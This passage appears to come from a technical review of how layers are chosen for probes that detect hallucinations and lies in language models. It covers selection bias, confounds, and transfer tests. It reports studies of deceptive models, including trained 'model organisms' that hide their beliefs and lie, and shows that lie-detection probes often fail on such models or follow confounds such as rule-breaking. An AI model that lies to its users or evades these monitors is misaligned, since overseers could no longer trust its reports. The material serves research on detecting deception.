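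Lee and colleagues estimate that moving from the middle layer to LayerMix would cut false alarms by 15–20% in a detector that catches 90% of hallucinations. That gain is worthwhile, but the strength of the penalty mattered more. On instruction-tuned versions of the models, a penalty 1,000 times stronger raised the oracle layer's mean AUROC from 0.935 to 0.957, twice the gain from choosing the best layer over the middle one.

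LayerMix beat the oracle layer by only 0.002. The comparison slightly favours the oracle layer, which is the best of about 30 on the evaluation data, whereas LayerMix picks its layers using training data. But two of the paper's own tables also differ by 0.002, giving 0.937 and 0.939 for the same oracle layer of Llama-3.1-8B on TruthfulQA, so it is safer to conclude that LayerMix does about as well as the oracle layer. It matched or beat the oracle layer in 72 of 75 combinations of model and dataset, with 25 models of 0.5 to 70 billion parameters.

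The paper doesn't report a separate score for the single layer that cross-validation ranks first, which is the obvious alternative to averaging five layers. In its comparison of different numbers of layers, the one-layer version is labelled "oracle" and has the oracle layer's scores. If cross-validation did find the best layer every time, which is plausible with thousands of labelled items, an ordinary sweep would have had no selection loss and averaging five layers would have added only 0.002.

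### A bias of at most 0.010

Lee and colleagues also reran "the full pipeline" with nested cross-validation, using five outer and three inner folds. The results differed from those of standard five-fold cross-validation by at most 0.010, and Lee and colleagues conclude that the optimistic bias is negligible.

The appendix doesn't name the method this check covers. "The full pipeline" suggests LayerMix, but according to the description of the main experiments, LayerMix already chose its layers by cross-validation inside the training folds. If so, the check compares one nested estimate with another and can't measure the bias of a flat estimate.

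Even taken at face value, a limit of 0.010 on the bias matters when comparing layers, because the oracle layer beats the middle layer by only 0.011. The middle layer is fixed in advance, so its score does not have this bias. If the oracle layer's score were 0.010 too high, its real advantage would be about 0.001.

The actual bias is probably much smaller. An AUROC of 0.94 on 4,135 items has a standard error of about 0.004. With ten equally good layers and a correlation of 0.8, as in the earlier plateau calculation, the bias would be about 0.003 on TruthfulQA and 0.001 on HaluEval-Dialogue. It could be somewhat larger on TruthfulQA, where several answers belong to the same question. Most of the 0.011 is therefore probably real, although Lee and colleagues found the oracle layer significantly better than the middle one in only six of nine conditions.

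A small pilot suggests that the kind of data matters far more than the layer. Lee and colleagues took the mass-mean direction from ready-made TruthfulQA answers and applied it to 817 answers that Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct had written itself, of which 447 were factual. The AUROC was 0.477, about one standard error below chance. The mass-mean direction scored 0.815 on ready-made answers in the base version of the model, so the drop is about 0.34, some 30 times the gap between the middle and best layers. Lee and colleagues compare 0.477 with 0.943, the score of the best probe on ready-made answers, but this is a less fair comparison because that probe was a logistic regression.

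### Choosing a layer by intrinsic dimension

LayerMix needs labels to rank the layers, but Wang and colleagues looked for a criterion that doesn't. They trained small neural networks to predict whether a model's answer was correct, using the model's hidden state at the last generated token. They used two datasets of summaries and five question-answering datasets, each of the five with 9,000 training answers, 1,000 validation answers and at least 7,405 test answers.

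They compared seven ways to choose the layer. The scores below are average test AUROCs for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Mistral-7B-Instruct:

| Choose the layer with | Uses labels? | Questions, Llama | Questions, Mistral | Summaries, Llama | Summaries, Mistral |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest validation loss | Yes | 0.725 | 0.846 | 0.591 | 0.712 |
| Largest gradient relative to the probe's weights | Yes | 0.688 | 0.771 | 0.577 | 0.730 |
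| Most consistent gradients across examples | Yes | 0.603 | 0.744 | 0.550 | 0.710 |
| Highest effective rank (hidden states spread over the most directions) | No | 0.686 | 0.739 | 0.592 | 0.701 |
| Lowest curvature (hidden states turn least from token to token) | No | 0.697 | 0.847 | 0.571 | 0.741 |
| Highest intrinsic dimension | No | 0.684 | 0.807 | 0.600 | 0.734 |
| First effective peak of intrinsic dimension | No | 0.725 | 0.853 | 0.608 | 0.771 |

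(A gradient is the signal that tells a probe how to change its weights during training.)

Intrinsic dimension is the smallest number of coordinates that can describe a set of points without losing much. A curved sheet in a space of 4,096 dimensions, for example, has an intrinsic dimension of 2. Wang and colleagues estimate it from distances between hidden states. For each answer, they find the distances $r_1$ and $r_2$ to the nearest and second-nearest hidden states of other answers at the same layer, and compute $\mu=r_2/r_1$. If the points are spread evenly in $d$ dimensions around each answer,

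$$P(\mu>m)=m^{-d},\qquad\text{so}\qquad -\ln P(\mu>m)=d\,\ln m.$$

The median ratio is $2^{1/d}$, which is 2 in one dimension and about 1.07 in ten, so in high dimensions the two nearest neighbours are almost equally far away. Plotting the left side of the second equation against $\ln m$ should give a straight line through zero, and its slope estimates $d$ without using any truth labels.

The intrinsic dimension typically peaks in the middle layers and may rise to a second, higher peak near the output. Wang and colleagues suggest that the first peak reflects abstract meaning and the second the wording of the next token, which would explain why the highest value often picks too late a layer. Their rule is therefore to take the first peak, after discarding minor bumps:

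1. Find every layer whose intrinsic dimension is higher than that of both neighbours.
2. Starting from the earliest such peak, look at the next $w$ layers. Discard the peak if the dimension rises at every step from the first of those layers to the last and ends above the peak.
3. Choose the earliest peak that remains. If none remains, choose the earliest peak of all.

With $w=7$, a bump at layer 3 doesn't count if the dimension then rises without a break from layer 4 to layer 10 and ends higher than at layer 3.

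On the question-answering datasets, the first-peak rule was hardly better than validation loss. Across five models, each tested at two token positions, its average AUROC was higher in nine of ten comparisons, but the mean lead was only 0.002. It is also faster, taking about 10 seconds rather than 30 to cover all 32 layers, but the difference hardly matters. Wang and colleagues claim that no earlier criterion is consistently satisfactory. For validation loss, their evidence comes mostly from the summaries, where the first-peak rule led by 0.017 on Llama and 0.060 on Mistral.

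Noise in 800 to 1,000 validation items can hardly explain a gap of 0.060. A more likely cause is that validation loss and AUROC measure different things. A probe that ranks answers well but gives overconfident probabilities can have both a high loss and a high AUROC. Wang and colleagues didn't test the most common rule, which is to choose the layer with the highest validation AUROC, so their results don't show that this rule would also fail on summaries.

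The first-peak rule also involves some tuning. The look-ahead window $w$ was 7 for most models but 3 for Llama-3.2-1B, the smallest. Scores changed little across a range of windows, except that longer ones did visibly better on TriviaQA at one of the two token positions. Wang and colleagues also developed the rule by studying how intrinsic dimension varied across layers on these benchmarks, so the benchmarks are not an entirely independent test of it. They seem to have added the summaries later, since their abstract on the conference's website mentions only five datasets. That could make the summaries a better test, and the rule ranked first on both.

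In the same experiments, the choice of token sometimes mattered much more than the choice of layer. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct often kept writing after it had answered, repeating or contradicting itself. When the probe read the last token of the first sentence instead of the last token of the whole output, its average AUROC with the first-peak rule rose from 0.725 to 0.875. The average for Mistral, which usually stopped after one sentence, rose only from 0.853 to 0.869.

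### How far the best layer moves

A layer fixed in advance works well only if the best layer stays in roughly the same place. It doesn't always, as the sweeps in *Prompt Embedding Probes (PEP)* show. Its main method adds a few trained vectors to the model's input before reading a hidden state. Mrykhin and Malykh swept the layers of three Qwen3 models, each on three datasets. When the probe read the finished answer, the median best layers were:

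| Model | Layers | Median best layer | Share of depth | Layers before the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | 28 | 19 | 68% | 9 |
| Qwen3-8B | 36 | 25 | 69% | 11 |
| Qwen3-32B | 64 | 57 | 89% | 7 |

Mrykhin and Malykh suggest that the best layer's position is more stable when counted from the end than when expressed as a fraction of depth. They may be right, but each median summarises only three sweeps. For the smallest model on medical exam questions, neither an ordinary linear probe nor their method scored above 0.52 on the test set. The "best" layer in that sweep was probably due to chance, but it still counts towards the median.

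They also ran a version of their method with every setting fixed in advance, including the probe's layer, which they set at 60% of the model's depth. In the largest model, that is around layer 38, nearly 20 layers before the median best layer.

The best layer can also differ between probes on one model. In *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, the standard validation procedure chose a layer between 18 and 34 for eight of the ten probes on the 80-layer Llama 3.3 70B. The middle layer, around layer 40, would have been too late for all eight.

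Adjacent layers usually score about the same, but there are exceptions. Wang and colleagues fitted logistic regressions at their chosen layer of Llama-3.1-8B and at the three layers on either side. On TriviaQA, all seven AUROCs were between 0.847 and 0.856. On PsiloQA, the chosen layer scored 0.885, the next layer 0.792, and the two after that 0.856 and 0.873. Noise in the roughly 8,000 test items is far too small to explain the drop. Neighbouring hidden states are similar, so unstable fitting seems a more likely cause than a real loss of information at one layer. Averaging over layers would guard against a bad fit at any one of them.

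A selection rule should at least beat a random choice. Gupta and Buscaldi (2026), in *External Observers May See More Clearly*, tried this on SmolLM2, a model with 1.7 billion parameters. Their detectors look for the first token of each hallucinated passage, using outputs from five attention blocks and five feed-forward blocks, the two main parts of each layer. To choose the blocks, they averaged each block's output over factual tokens and over hallucinated ones, and kept the blocks where the two averages pointed in the most different directions. After a first round of peer review, they repeated the experiment with five blocks of each kind drawn at random. For the simplest classifier, the results were:

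| Measure | Chosen blocks | Random blocks |
|---|---|---|
| Precision (share of flagged tokens that really start a hallucination) | 0.32 | 0.36 |
| Recall (share of such starts that the detector finds) | 0.39 | 0.56 |
| F1 (precision and recall combined) | 0.35 | 0.44 |
| Area under the precision–recall curve | 0.330 | 0.380 |
| AUROC | 0.900 | 0.854 |

With three more complex classifiers, the random blocks also had higher precision, recall and F1. Gupta and Buscaldi call the loss in AUROC marginal, but 0.046 is about three standard errors for a test set with 265 hallucination starts. They drew only one random set, though, and trained each classifier once. The result is a reason to distrust this selection rule, but it doesn't show that layers don't matter, since ten random blocks are likely to include some good ones.

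Ranking layers by Cohen's d, a measure of class separation, also worked poorly in the LayerMix experiments. Averaging the five highest-ranked layers gave a mean AUROC of 0.943, below LayerMix's 0.954 and barely above the middle layer's 0.941.

### Alternatives to the top-scoring layer

**A fixed layer** needs no labels and has no selection bias, but there is little agreement on which layer to fix. *PARALLAX* (2026) combines four layers, at 60%, 70%, 80% and 85% of the model's depth. *Neural Probe-Based Hallucination Detection for Large Language Models* (Liang and Wang, 2025) puts its probe at 95% by default. A layer that late would probably have scored 0.02 to 0.03 below the best layer in the LayerMix experiments, but Liang and Wang's task is different because they score individual tokens.

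Liang and Wang also describe a search that tries only some of the layers. It fits a smooth curve to the results so far, uses the curve to decide which layer to try next, and repeats. They prove that this search finds the best layer if it runs long enough, assuming the error in each measurement is random noise. In practice, every trial uses the same validation set, so a layer that scores too high by chance will do so again if it is retried. A longer search therefore gets closer to the layer with the highest validation score, which may not have the highest true score.

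**The one-standard-error rule** is an old statistical method for choosing among nearly tied models. Applied to layers, it picks the earliest layer whose score is within one standard error of the best. In the invented sweep, the highest AUROC was 0.93 and the standard error was about 0.02, so the rule would pick the earliest layer that scored at least 0.91.

This makes the choice more stable when many layers have similar scores, and it reduces the bias. In the earlier example of ten equally good layers and 100 statements, the chosen layer's accuracy would look just under 1 point too high, compared with 3 points for the top-scoring layer. Bajwa and Poesio use a stricter version of the rule, taking the earliest layer only when several tie exactly for the best score.

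The rule is less suited to choosing layers than to choosing among ordinary models, where it picks the simplest candidate. A probe at an early layer is no simpler than one at a late layer, since both have the same number of weights. One standard error is also a rather wide margin. If two layers' scores have a correlation of 0.8, the standard error of their difference is only 0.63 times that of each score, so the rule can accept a layer that is clearly worse.

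Choosing an early layer is also risky if the validation data are too easy. In *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, the probe scored between 0.47 and 0.65 on five evaluations at layer 4, the layer chosen by validation. Using a later layer did not solve the problem, because at layer 22 the same probe scored 0.86 on one evaluation but 0.17 on another.

Averaging across layers reduces the effect of chance in any one layer's score. *HalluTracer* (2026) compares an average over all layers with a single layer chosen separately in each training fold. On held-out data, the average had the higher AUROC in all 18 conditions, by 0.55 to 5.15 points. For Mistral-Small-24B on one dataset, selection picked four different layers across the five folds, but single-layer selection still scored 97.5, compared with 98.2 for the average.

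In the LayerMix experiments, by contrast, averaging all the layers did worse than using the best single layer. The weak layers did the most harm on TruthfulQA, where the average scored 0.916 and the oracle layer 0.940. On FaithDial, the average scored higher than even LayerMix. These results may differ from those in *HalluTracer* partly because *HalluTracer* picks its single layer by a signal-to-noise ratio, which may be a poor guide to AUROC. Averaging a few good layers seems safer when there are enough labels to identify them.

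These are the main trade-offs:

| Rule | Labels needed to choose | Can choosing inflate the score? | Main risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Layer fixed in advance | None | No | The layer may be far from the best |
| One-standard-error rule | Yes | Yes, but less than with the top score | It may accept an early, weaker layer |
| Average of the top five layers | Yes | Yes, unless separate data supply the score | There is no single layer to study or intervene on |
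| Average of all layers | None | No | Weak layers pull the result down |
| First peak of intrinsic dimension | None, only hidden states | No, if the window is fixed beforehand | The rule may not hold for new models or tasks |

All of them still need labels to train the probes.

### Fewer than 200 labelled statements

No published study seems to have directly measured how much a layer sweep inflates a truthfulness probe's score when there are fewer than about 200 labelled statements. The claim that the bias is worst with so few statements rests on statistical theory and evidence from other fields.

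*The Confidence Manifold* (2026) comes close to directly measuring how much selection inflates a probe's score. It compares nested and ordinary cross-validation for probes that predict whether an answer is correct. The AUROCs were 0.905 nested and 0.910 ordinary for Qwen2-7B, and 0.788 nested and 0.761 ordinary for GPT-2-Large. The paper concludes that selection doesn't inflate its scores, but the ordinary score couldn't show selection bias because it always used the same setting for compressing the hidden states. Only the nested version chose among settings, ten in all, and it didn't search over layers.

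The small-sample results for LayerMix compare types of classifier. With 200 labels or fewer, logistic regression on the full hidden state did worse than partial least squares, a method that first compresses the hidden state to a few directions related to the labels. With 500 or more, logistic regression did better. This is a reason to consider a simpler probe when only 100 labels are available, but the experiment doesn't measure how inflated the best layer's score would be.

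*Training-free Truthfulness Detection via Sparse MLP Value Vectors* (2025) used even fewer labels, choosing model components with just 30 examples. Using the full training set usually gave better results, though in a few cases the results were almost the same or slightly worse. The comparison favours the full set because the paper reports the best of several settings for it on each dataset. The comparison is about selection loss, not selection bias.

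Layer sweeps on subjects other than truthfulness provide direct measurements. In *Controlled Evaluation of EEG Foundation Models*, choosing the layer on validation data instead of test data lowered the reported peak by 0.034 on average over 36 combinations of model and dataset, and by 0.191 in the worst case. These drops, and the much smaller differences in *Character Information in Language Models*, combine the luck in the best test score with the loss from choosing an imperfect layer on validation data.

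*Architecture Determines Observability of Transformers* (2026) used validation data to choose a layer for each of 12 language models, then tested that layer. The test score was lower than the validation score in nine models, and the average absolute gap was 4.3%. Without any bias, nine or more of the 12 would score lower about 7% of the time, so this is only weak evidence of inflation. The top three layers were nearly tied in every model, which limits how much choosing among them could inflate the score.

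Most of the evidence on small samples comes from outside language models. Varma and Simon found a bias of 12 points with 40 samples and no signal. *RobustModelMaker* (2026), about a tool for scientific machine learning, cites experiments in which inflation was worst with sample sizes in the low hundreds. In simulations of randomized experiments, *Valuing Winners* (2026) found that the bias was largest when samples were small, measurements were noisy and candidates were nearly tied. These conditions often all hold in a layer sweep on 100 statements.

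If only 100 statements were available to compare layers for the LayerMix probes, then under the same assumptions as before, an AUROC of 0.95 would have a standard error of about 0.023, and the best score among ten equally good layers would be about 0.016 too high. That error is larger than the oracle layer's 0.011 advantage over the middle layer. A researcher with so few labels could use the middle layer, or an average of several fixed layers, and keep the labels for training and testing.

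The bias would not be hard to measure directly. A researcher could save the hidden states for all 20,000 items in HaluEval-Dialogue, draw 100 at random, run a full layer sweep on them, and compare the best layer's cross-validated score with its score on the other 19,900. Repeating this a thousand times would give the average bias, and repeating it with samples of 50, 200 or 500 items would show how quickly the bias shrinks as the sample grows.

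## Why an unbiased score may still not measure truthfulness

Suppose the layer-14 probe from the invented sweep scores an AUROC of 0.92 on 200 test statements that had no part in producing it. Readers could draw three conclusions from that score:

1. The probe would score about 0.92 on new statements from the same source.
2. It would do about as well on other kinds of data, such as answers that the model wrote itself.
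3. It scores well because it tracks truth and not a confound, which is some other property that goes with truth in the training data.

Nested cross-validation and a held-out test set from the same source support conclusions only about new statements from that source. If every true statement in a dataset were longer than every false one, a probe that measured only length would have an AUROC of 1, even on a large test set that the researcher had carefully kept separate.

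Researchers need a transfer test to find out whether the score holds on kinds of data that were not used to train or select the probe. Even a probe that scores well on this test may be detecting a confound that occurs in both datasets. To rule out a particular confound, researchers need data in which it is not correlated with truth.

### How a layer sweep can favour a confound

A simple model shows how a sweep can pick a layer for the wrong reason even when luck plays no part. Let $t$ be 1 for a true statement and −1 for a false one, and let $c$ be 1 if the confound is present and −1 if it is absent. Suppose the probe at some layer outputs

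$$\text{score}=a\,t+b\,c+\text{noise},$$

where $a$ and $b$ are how strongly the probe responds to truth and to the confound, and the noise is normal with standard deviation 1. In the training and validation data, the confound always goes with truth, so $c=t$. In a test that reverses the confound, $c=-t$. The two AUROCs are

$$\Phi\big(\sqrt2\,(a+b)\big)\ \text{on validation data},\qquad \Phi\big(\sqrt2\,(a-b)\big)\ \text{with the confound reversed},$$

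where $\Phi(x)$ is the chance that a standard normal variable falls below $x$. Here are two invented layers:

| Layer | Response to truth, $a$ | Response to confound, $b$ | Validation AUROC | AUROC with confound reversed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1.0 | 0.5 | 0.983 | 0.760 |
| B | 0.5 | 1.5 | 0.998 | 0.079 |

The sweep picks layer B, and a held-out test from the same source would confirm that B is better on data from that source. The validation score depends only on the sum $a+b$, so it does not measure how much of the sum comes from truth.

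The model also helps interpret low scores. An AUROC near 0 on reversed data means that the probe consistently follows the confound. An AUROC of 0.5 could mean that the probe responds to neither property, or that $a$ and $b$ are equal and cancel out.

### Role-played falsehoods and three reversed confounds

In *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues tested nine existing probes on data that reverse likely confounds. They first had models play 15 characters whose beliefs contradict the facts. Five are from the present day (such as a flat-earther), five from fiction (such as a wizard from the Harry Potter books) and five from history (such as a medieval physician).

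Llama 3.3 70B, Gemma 3 27B and Gemma 4 31B each answered 1,486 yes-or-no questions twice, each time in a short sentence, for a total of 8,916 answers. With a system prompt (an instruction placed before the conversation) to be a helpful assistant, the model answered that the 1969 Moon landing was real, but with the prompt "You are a staunch conspiracy theorist", it answered that the government had filmed the landing on a Hollywood set.

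Von Klinski and colleagues kept only questions that the model answered correctly as an assistant. When the model then answered falsely while playing a character, they counted the answer as a lie because it contradicts what the model says by default. That definition is debatable, since a model that plays a flat-earther on request isn't obviously deceiving anyone. They acknowledge this, but argue that a user who reads the false answer could come to the same harm whether or not the model is being deceptive. A probe designed to detect deceptive intent could therefore do badly on these data and still work as designed.

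In the data as collected, the system prompt reveals the label. Every true answer follows the assistant prompt and every false answer follows a character's prompt, so a probe could get a perfect score just by detecting that the model is playing a character. In the shared-persona condition, von Klinski and colleagues put both answers after the character's prompt, so the prompt no longer distinguishes them. This change also reverses two other properties. The true answer is now the one the model is less likely to write, and the one that disobeys the instruction to stay in character.

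They also built three smaller datasets, each aimed at a single confound:

- **Likelihood** (200 answers). The model sees a long quiz in which wrong answers earn points and nearly all the earlier answers are wrong. When the next question asks whether 11 is prime, "No" is far more likely than "Yes".
- **Persona belief** (200 answers). The system prompt describes Nora, who privately thinks that 7 × 6 is 13, and adds that the reply may agree or disagree with her. The true answer contradicts her belief and the false one matches it.
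- **Compliance** (400 answers). The model has to give a sum in square brackets. The correct answer breaks this rule, "(13)", and the wrong one follows it, "[11]". Other items require round brackets, so a probe can't get a low score merely by responding to one shape of bracket.

On all three, an AUROC of 1 means that the probe ranks the answers by truth, and 0 means that it ranks them by the confound. The results for Llama 3.3 70B were:

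| What the probe learned from | Persona answers, own prompts | Shared persona | Likelihood | Persona belief | Compliance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True and false statements | 0.628 | 0.607 | 0.982 | 0.621 | 0.070 |
| The same statements in chat format | 0.899 | 0.885 | 1.000 | 0.791 | 0.105 |
| Facts after "honest" or "dishonest" instructions | 0.862 | 0.438 | 0.399 | 0.747 | 0.170 |
| Facts after "honest" or "untruthful" instructions | 0.921 | 0.824 | 0.588 | 1.000 | 0.069 |
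| Role-play with a motive to deceive or be honest | 0.941 | 0.819 | 0.720 | 0.640 | 0.393 |
| Answers to "Did you lie?" | 0.901 | 0.328 | 1.000 | 0.993 | 0.141 |
| Honest and dishonest replies to the same prompt | 0.906 | 0.901 | 0.639 | 1.000 | 0.032 |
| "Yes" and "no" to "Are you a helpful AI?" | 0.549 | 0.325 | 0.791 | 1.000 | 0.046 |
| "Yes" and "No" to "Are you being deceptive?" | 0.196 | 0.655 | 0.643 | 0.000 | 0.956 |
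| New probe | 0.980 | 0.976 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |

Six of the nine existing probes scored between 0.86 and 0.94 when each persona answer had its own prompt. Two of those six fell below 0.5 when both answers shared a prompt. The "Did you lie?" probe, for example, dropped from 0.901 to 0.328.

The probes can't have failed mainly because the true answers were pasted into a conversation where the model would not have written them. Von Klinski and colleagues put both answers after the assistant prompt instead, which makes the false answers the misplaced ones. The "Did you lie?" probe then scored 0.991, and all ten probes averaged 0.798, compared with 0.676 in the shared-persona condition.

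The compliance results are the most worrying. Eight of the nine existing probes scored below 0.4, and seven of them scored below 0.2. In the simple model above, scores this low mean that $b$ is much larger than $a$. The ninth probe, based on "Are you being deceptive?", seems to pass with 0.956, but it scores well below chance on two of the other tests. Reversing its output to correct those two scores would lower its compliance score to 0.044.

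Von Klinski and colleagues suggest that a probe may learn to detect rule-breaking instead of falsehood, because developers train models to be honest and so a false statement normally breaks a rule. Likelihood seems to be less of a problem for probes trained on plain statements, which scored 0.982 and 1.000 on that test.

### A better layer, the same confound

For each probe, von Klinski and colleagues chose the earliest layer with the highest AUROC on validation data from the probe's own training set. This rule gave layers 4 and 5 of 80 for two probes from *Detecting Strategic Deception with Linear Probes* (2025) by Goldowsky-Dill, Chughtai and colleagues. One, known as the RepE probe, was trained on facts that followed "honest" or "dishonest" instructions. The other, the "Are you being deceptive?" probe, subtracts the hidden state for "No" from the one for "Yes".

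Von Klinski and colleagues thought these layers would put the two probes at a disadvantage, so for the main results they chose layers 22 and 36, where the probes did best on a separate role-play dataset. They also reported the early layers:

| Probe and layer | Persona answers, own prompts | Shared persona | Likelihood | Persona belief | Compliance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RepE, layer 4 | 0.645 | 0.472 | 0.493 | 0.551 | 0.520 |
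| RepE, layer 22 | 0.862 | 0.438 | 0.399 | 0.747 | 0.170 |
| "Are you being deceptive?", layer 5 | 0.470 | 0.474 | 0.409 | 0.292 | 0.505 |
| "Are you being deceptive?", layer 36 | 0.196 | 0.655 | 0.643 | 0.000 | 0.956 |

Moving the RepE probe from layer 4 to layer 22 raised its score on persona answers by 0.217. Most of this apparent reduction in selection loss may have come from detecting the character's prompt more reliably, since the score fell slightly in the shared-persona condition, from 0.472 to 0.438. The compliance score went from about chance to 0.170, so the probe also follows that confound much more strongly at layer 22.

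The other probe is harder to interpret because its direction is uncertain. At layer 36 it scores 0.196 on persona answers with their own prompts and 0.655 with a shared prompt. Reversing the probe would change these scores to 0.804 and 0.345, so one of the two is below 0.5 in either direction.

Ties in validation score might explain the choice of layers 4 and 5, but the paper doesn't give the scores at these layers, so this is a guess. The RepE probe's training labels depend entirely on whether the instruction contains "honest" or "dishonest", and hidden states at later tokens could carry that information after only a few layers. If many layers had a validation AUROC of 1.000, the rule would take the earliest. Ties are a weaker explanation for the other probe, which comes from a single pair of answers. That probe separates its own pair perfectly at every layer, so a tie on the pair would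 have led to the first layer, not layer 5.

### Choosing the layer on transfer data

According to von Klinski and colleagues, choosing the layer on role-play data is also consistent with what Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues did originally. There are two good reasons to choose the layer on data of a different kind from the training data. Layers that all score 1.000 on the training source may differ on harder data, which gives the researcher a basis for choosing between them. Transfer data can also expose a layer that depends on a confound, if the confound is absent or reversed there. In the invented example, choosing on the reversed data would have picked layer A.

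The RepE probe shows that this condition is easy to miss. Each character in the role-play dataset has a reason either to lie or to be honest, so the situation described in the prompt probably still helps to predict the label. If so, choosing the layer on these data would do little to avoid a probe that detects that situation.

Choosing the layer on transfer data also has a drawback, because the dataset used for the choice is no longer a held-out test, and the winning layer's score on it has a selection bias. The five evaluations in the table did not influence the choice of layers 22 and 36, so their results are still fair. But labelled datasets of different kinds are scarcer than labelled statements, and a researcher who has four such datasets and uses one to pick the layer has only three left to test on.

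*The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* goes further and uses transfer scores to choose nearly everything about its probe. Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues built a dataset with five kinds of truth: definitions, facts about the world, logic, fiction and ethics. They trained a probe on one kind, tested it on the others, and averaged the AUROCs. On Llama 3.3 70B, they compared every fifth layer by this score and kept the best five. At those layers, they compared three types of probe and three ways of combining the tokens, then tried six penalty strengths. They chose logistic regression on the average hidden state at layer 33.

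Ying and colleagues report transfer between these same kinds of truth as a main result, so in principle those scores are too high. Each average covers thousands of statements, so the excess is probably only a few thousandths. They also tested the probe on several kinds of data that they had not used for tuning, and it did poorly on two of them.

One dataset covered sycophantic lying, in which a user who claims to have a PhD states an answer and the model abandons its own to agree. In the other, a true or false statement follows a prompt asking the model to pretend to be dishonest. Probes trained on the five kinds of truth had an AUROC of only about 0.55 on these two datasets. A layer that transfers well among five kinds of data can therefore still be nearly useless on a sixth or seventh.

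A forum post, *How well do truth probes generalise?*, handles the statements more strictly but has the same difficulty with the datasets. It compares eight ways of fitting a probe, 18 training datasets and 10 layers of Llama-2-13b-chat, or 1,440 probes in all. The winner was a mass-mean probe at layer 21, trained on a text-classification dataset. It recovered 92.8% of the accuracy of probes trained directly on each dataset. (Guessing would recover 56% on a two-way task where the direct probe is 90% accurate.)

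The post chooses the winning probe on the validation part of each dataset and reports its score on the test part, so a chance fit to the statements used for selection does not inflate the score. But the same 18 datasets were used for both choosing and reporting, and the winner may suit them better than it would suit others. The effect is probably small, since changing the layer, the training dataset or the fitting method made little difference.

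One remedy is nested cross-validation with whole datasets as the outer folds. The researcher holds out each dataset in turn, chooses the layer by how well probes transfer among the others, and scores that choice once on the held-out dataset. The average score estimates how well the procedure works on a new kind of data. With only five or six datasets, the estimate would be very rough, and it would still be too high if the datasets shared a confound.

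### How much probes lose on other kinds of data

An early measurement of the loss comes from Liu, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *On the Universal Truthfulness Hyperplane Inside LLMs*. They trained probes on TruthfulQA and tested them on held-out TruthfulQA questions and on eight other datasets, covering factual questions, summaries and sentence completion. The accuracies, in per cent, were:

| Method | TruthfulQA, held out | Average of eight other datasets |
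|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 82.3 | 54.4 |
| Mass-mean probe | 77.1 | 50.7 |
| Asking the model whether the answer is correct | 63.0 | 63.3 |

Liu and colleagues report an average loss of 25 points, and these two probes lose 28 and 26. Logistic regression beats asking the model by 19 points on held-out TruthfulQA questions but trails it by 9 on the other datasets. The held-out test was sound, but using it to choose a method for the other datasets would have led to the wrong choice.

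These figures may exaggerate how much information the probes lost. The probes may still rank the answers in the other datasets fairly well, even if the threshold that suited TruthfulQA is wrong for them. The default threshold was similarly wrong for Azaria and Mitchell's generated sentences.

Several newer studies find similar losses on new data that are closer to what a lie detector would be used on. Servedio, De Bellis and colleagues (2025), in *Are the Hidden States Hiding Something?*, built more realistic datasets for two open models. They partly confirmed earlier findings, but found that transfer to statements the models generated themselves was still difficult. The failed LayerMix pilot is consistent with this, since a direction learned from ready-made answers did no better than chance on the model's own answers.

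*Did you lie?* (Cooney, Africa and Irving, 2026) compared lies told on instruction with lies that come from training. The trained liars were 13 "model organisms", models trained to believe one thing and say another, with the hidden belief visible in their written reasoning. Across 31 models, four detectors all did better on instructed lies when the model was more capable. On the trained liars, the detectors that use hidden states or output probabilities did much worse.

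Only a judge that reads the model's written reasoning still performed well, with a balanced accuracy of 0.82. Cooney and colleagues note that this is partly an artefact, because the experiment selected beliefs that show up in the written reasoning. The drop in the other detectors' scores is harder to explain away, and it means good results on instructed lies are weak evidence that a detector will catch lies a model learned in training.

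Some researchers now build transfer tests into their evaluations from the start. *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (2026) trains probes on instructed lies from four open models and also scores each fitted probe on up to three other types of lie. All three are available for Llama, two each for Mistral and Qwen, and one for Gemma, so an average over the available types would not compare the models fairly.

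### Truth or something that usually goes with it

Levinstein and Herrmann (2023) argue in *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models* that the problem is more than a shortage of test data. They repeated Azaria and Mitchell's experiment on a larger model, with good results, then tested the probes on negated statements such as "The earth doesn't orbit the sun". Most of the probes did worse than guessing. Performance was still poor after they added negated statements on another topic to the training data. They concluded that the probes had probably learned some property that is correlated with truth in the training statements but not in slightly different ones.

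Their general argument is that researchers need statements they can confidently label true or false to train or test a probe. Such statements are mostly uncontroversial, so the true ones are also widely believed and found in many textbooks. A probe that detects "widely believed" would do as well on these data as one that detects "true". But people want a probe for claims whose truth they don't already know, and among those, a widely believed claim can be false.

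This argument applies to transfer tests as well as held-out ones, since every labelled dataset contains only statements that somebody could label. TruthfulQA partly addresses the problem, because its false answers are often common misconceptions. In the forum post, about 95% of the probes that recovered more than 80% of accuracy elsewhere also seemed to detect more than likelihood on TruthfulQA. This makes it less plausible that those probes only detect whether a statement sounds likely. It is weaker evidence against the possibility that they detect what experts believe, which would fit TruthfulQA's labels about as well as truth does.

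What a model has learned can also differ from what people know. *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models* (Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad, 2025) gives the example "The city of Bissau is in Congo". A map shows that this is false, but a model that never encountered Bissau in training has no basis for judging it. A probe with only two classes must still label the statement true or false, so Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad add a "neither" class, as Dies and colleagues do. In their tests on 16 models, common probes did not provide a truth direction that transferred reliably, and in some settings they did worse than asking the model directly.

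Von Klinski and colleagues avoid much of this problem by keeping only questions that the model answers correctly as an assistant. Even then, the result depends on what counts as a lie. They label a false answer as a lie even when the model is playing a character who believes it. In Ying and colleagues' "pretend you're dishonest" dataset, the user expects falsehoods, so a *true* statement counts as the lie. A probe that tracked literal truth perfectly would score 1 under the first labelling and 0 under the second. A low transfer score can therefore come from different definitions of a lie rather than from a confound.

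### Training on varied data

A probe may pick up whatever correlates with truth in its training data. One response is to train it on many kinds of data, in the hope that truth is all they have in common. Liu and colleagues trained on up to 41 datasets from 14 tasks and tested on three tasks kept out of training and tuning. On LLaMA2-7b-chat, logistic regression averaged 69.2% accuracy over the eight test datasets and the mass-mean probe averaged 70.5%, compared with 64.8% for asking the model. The mass-mean probe reached 77.1% on Mistral-7b.

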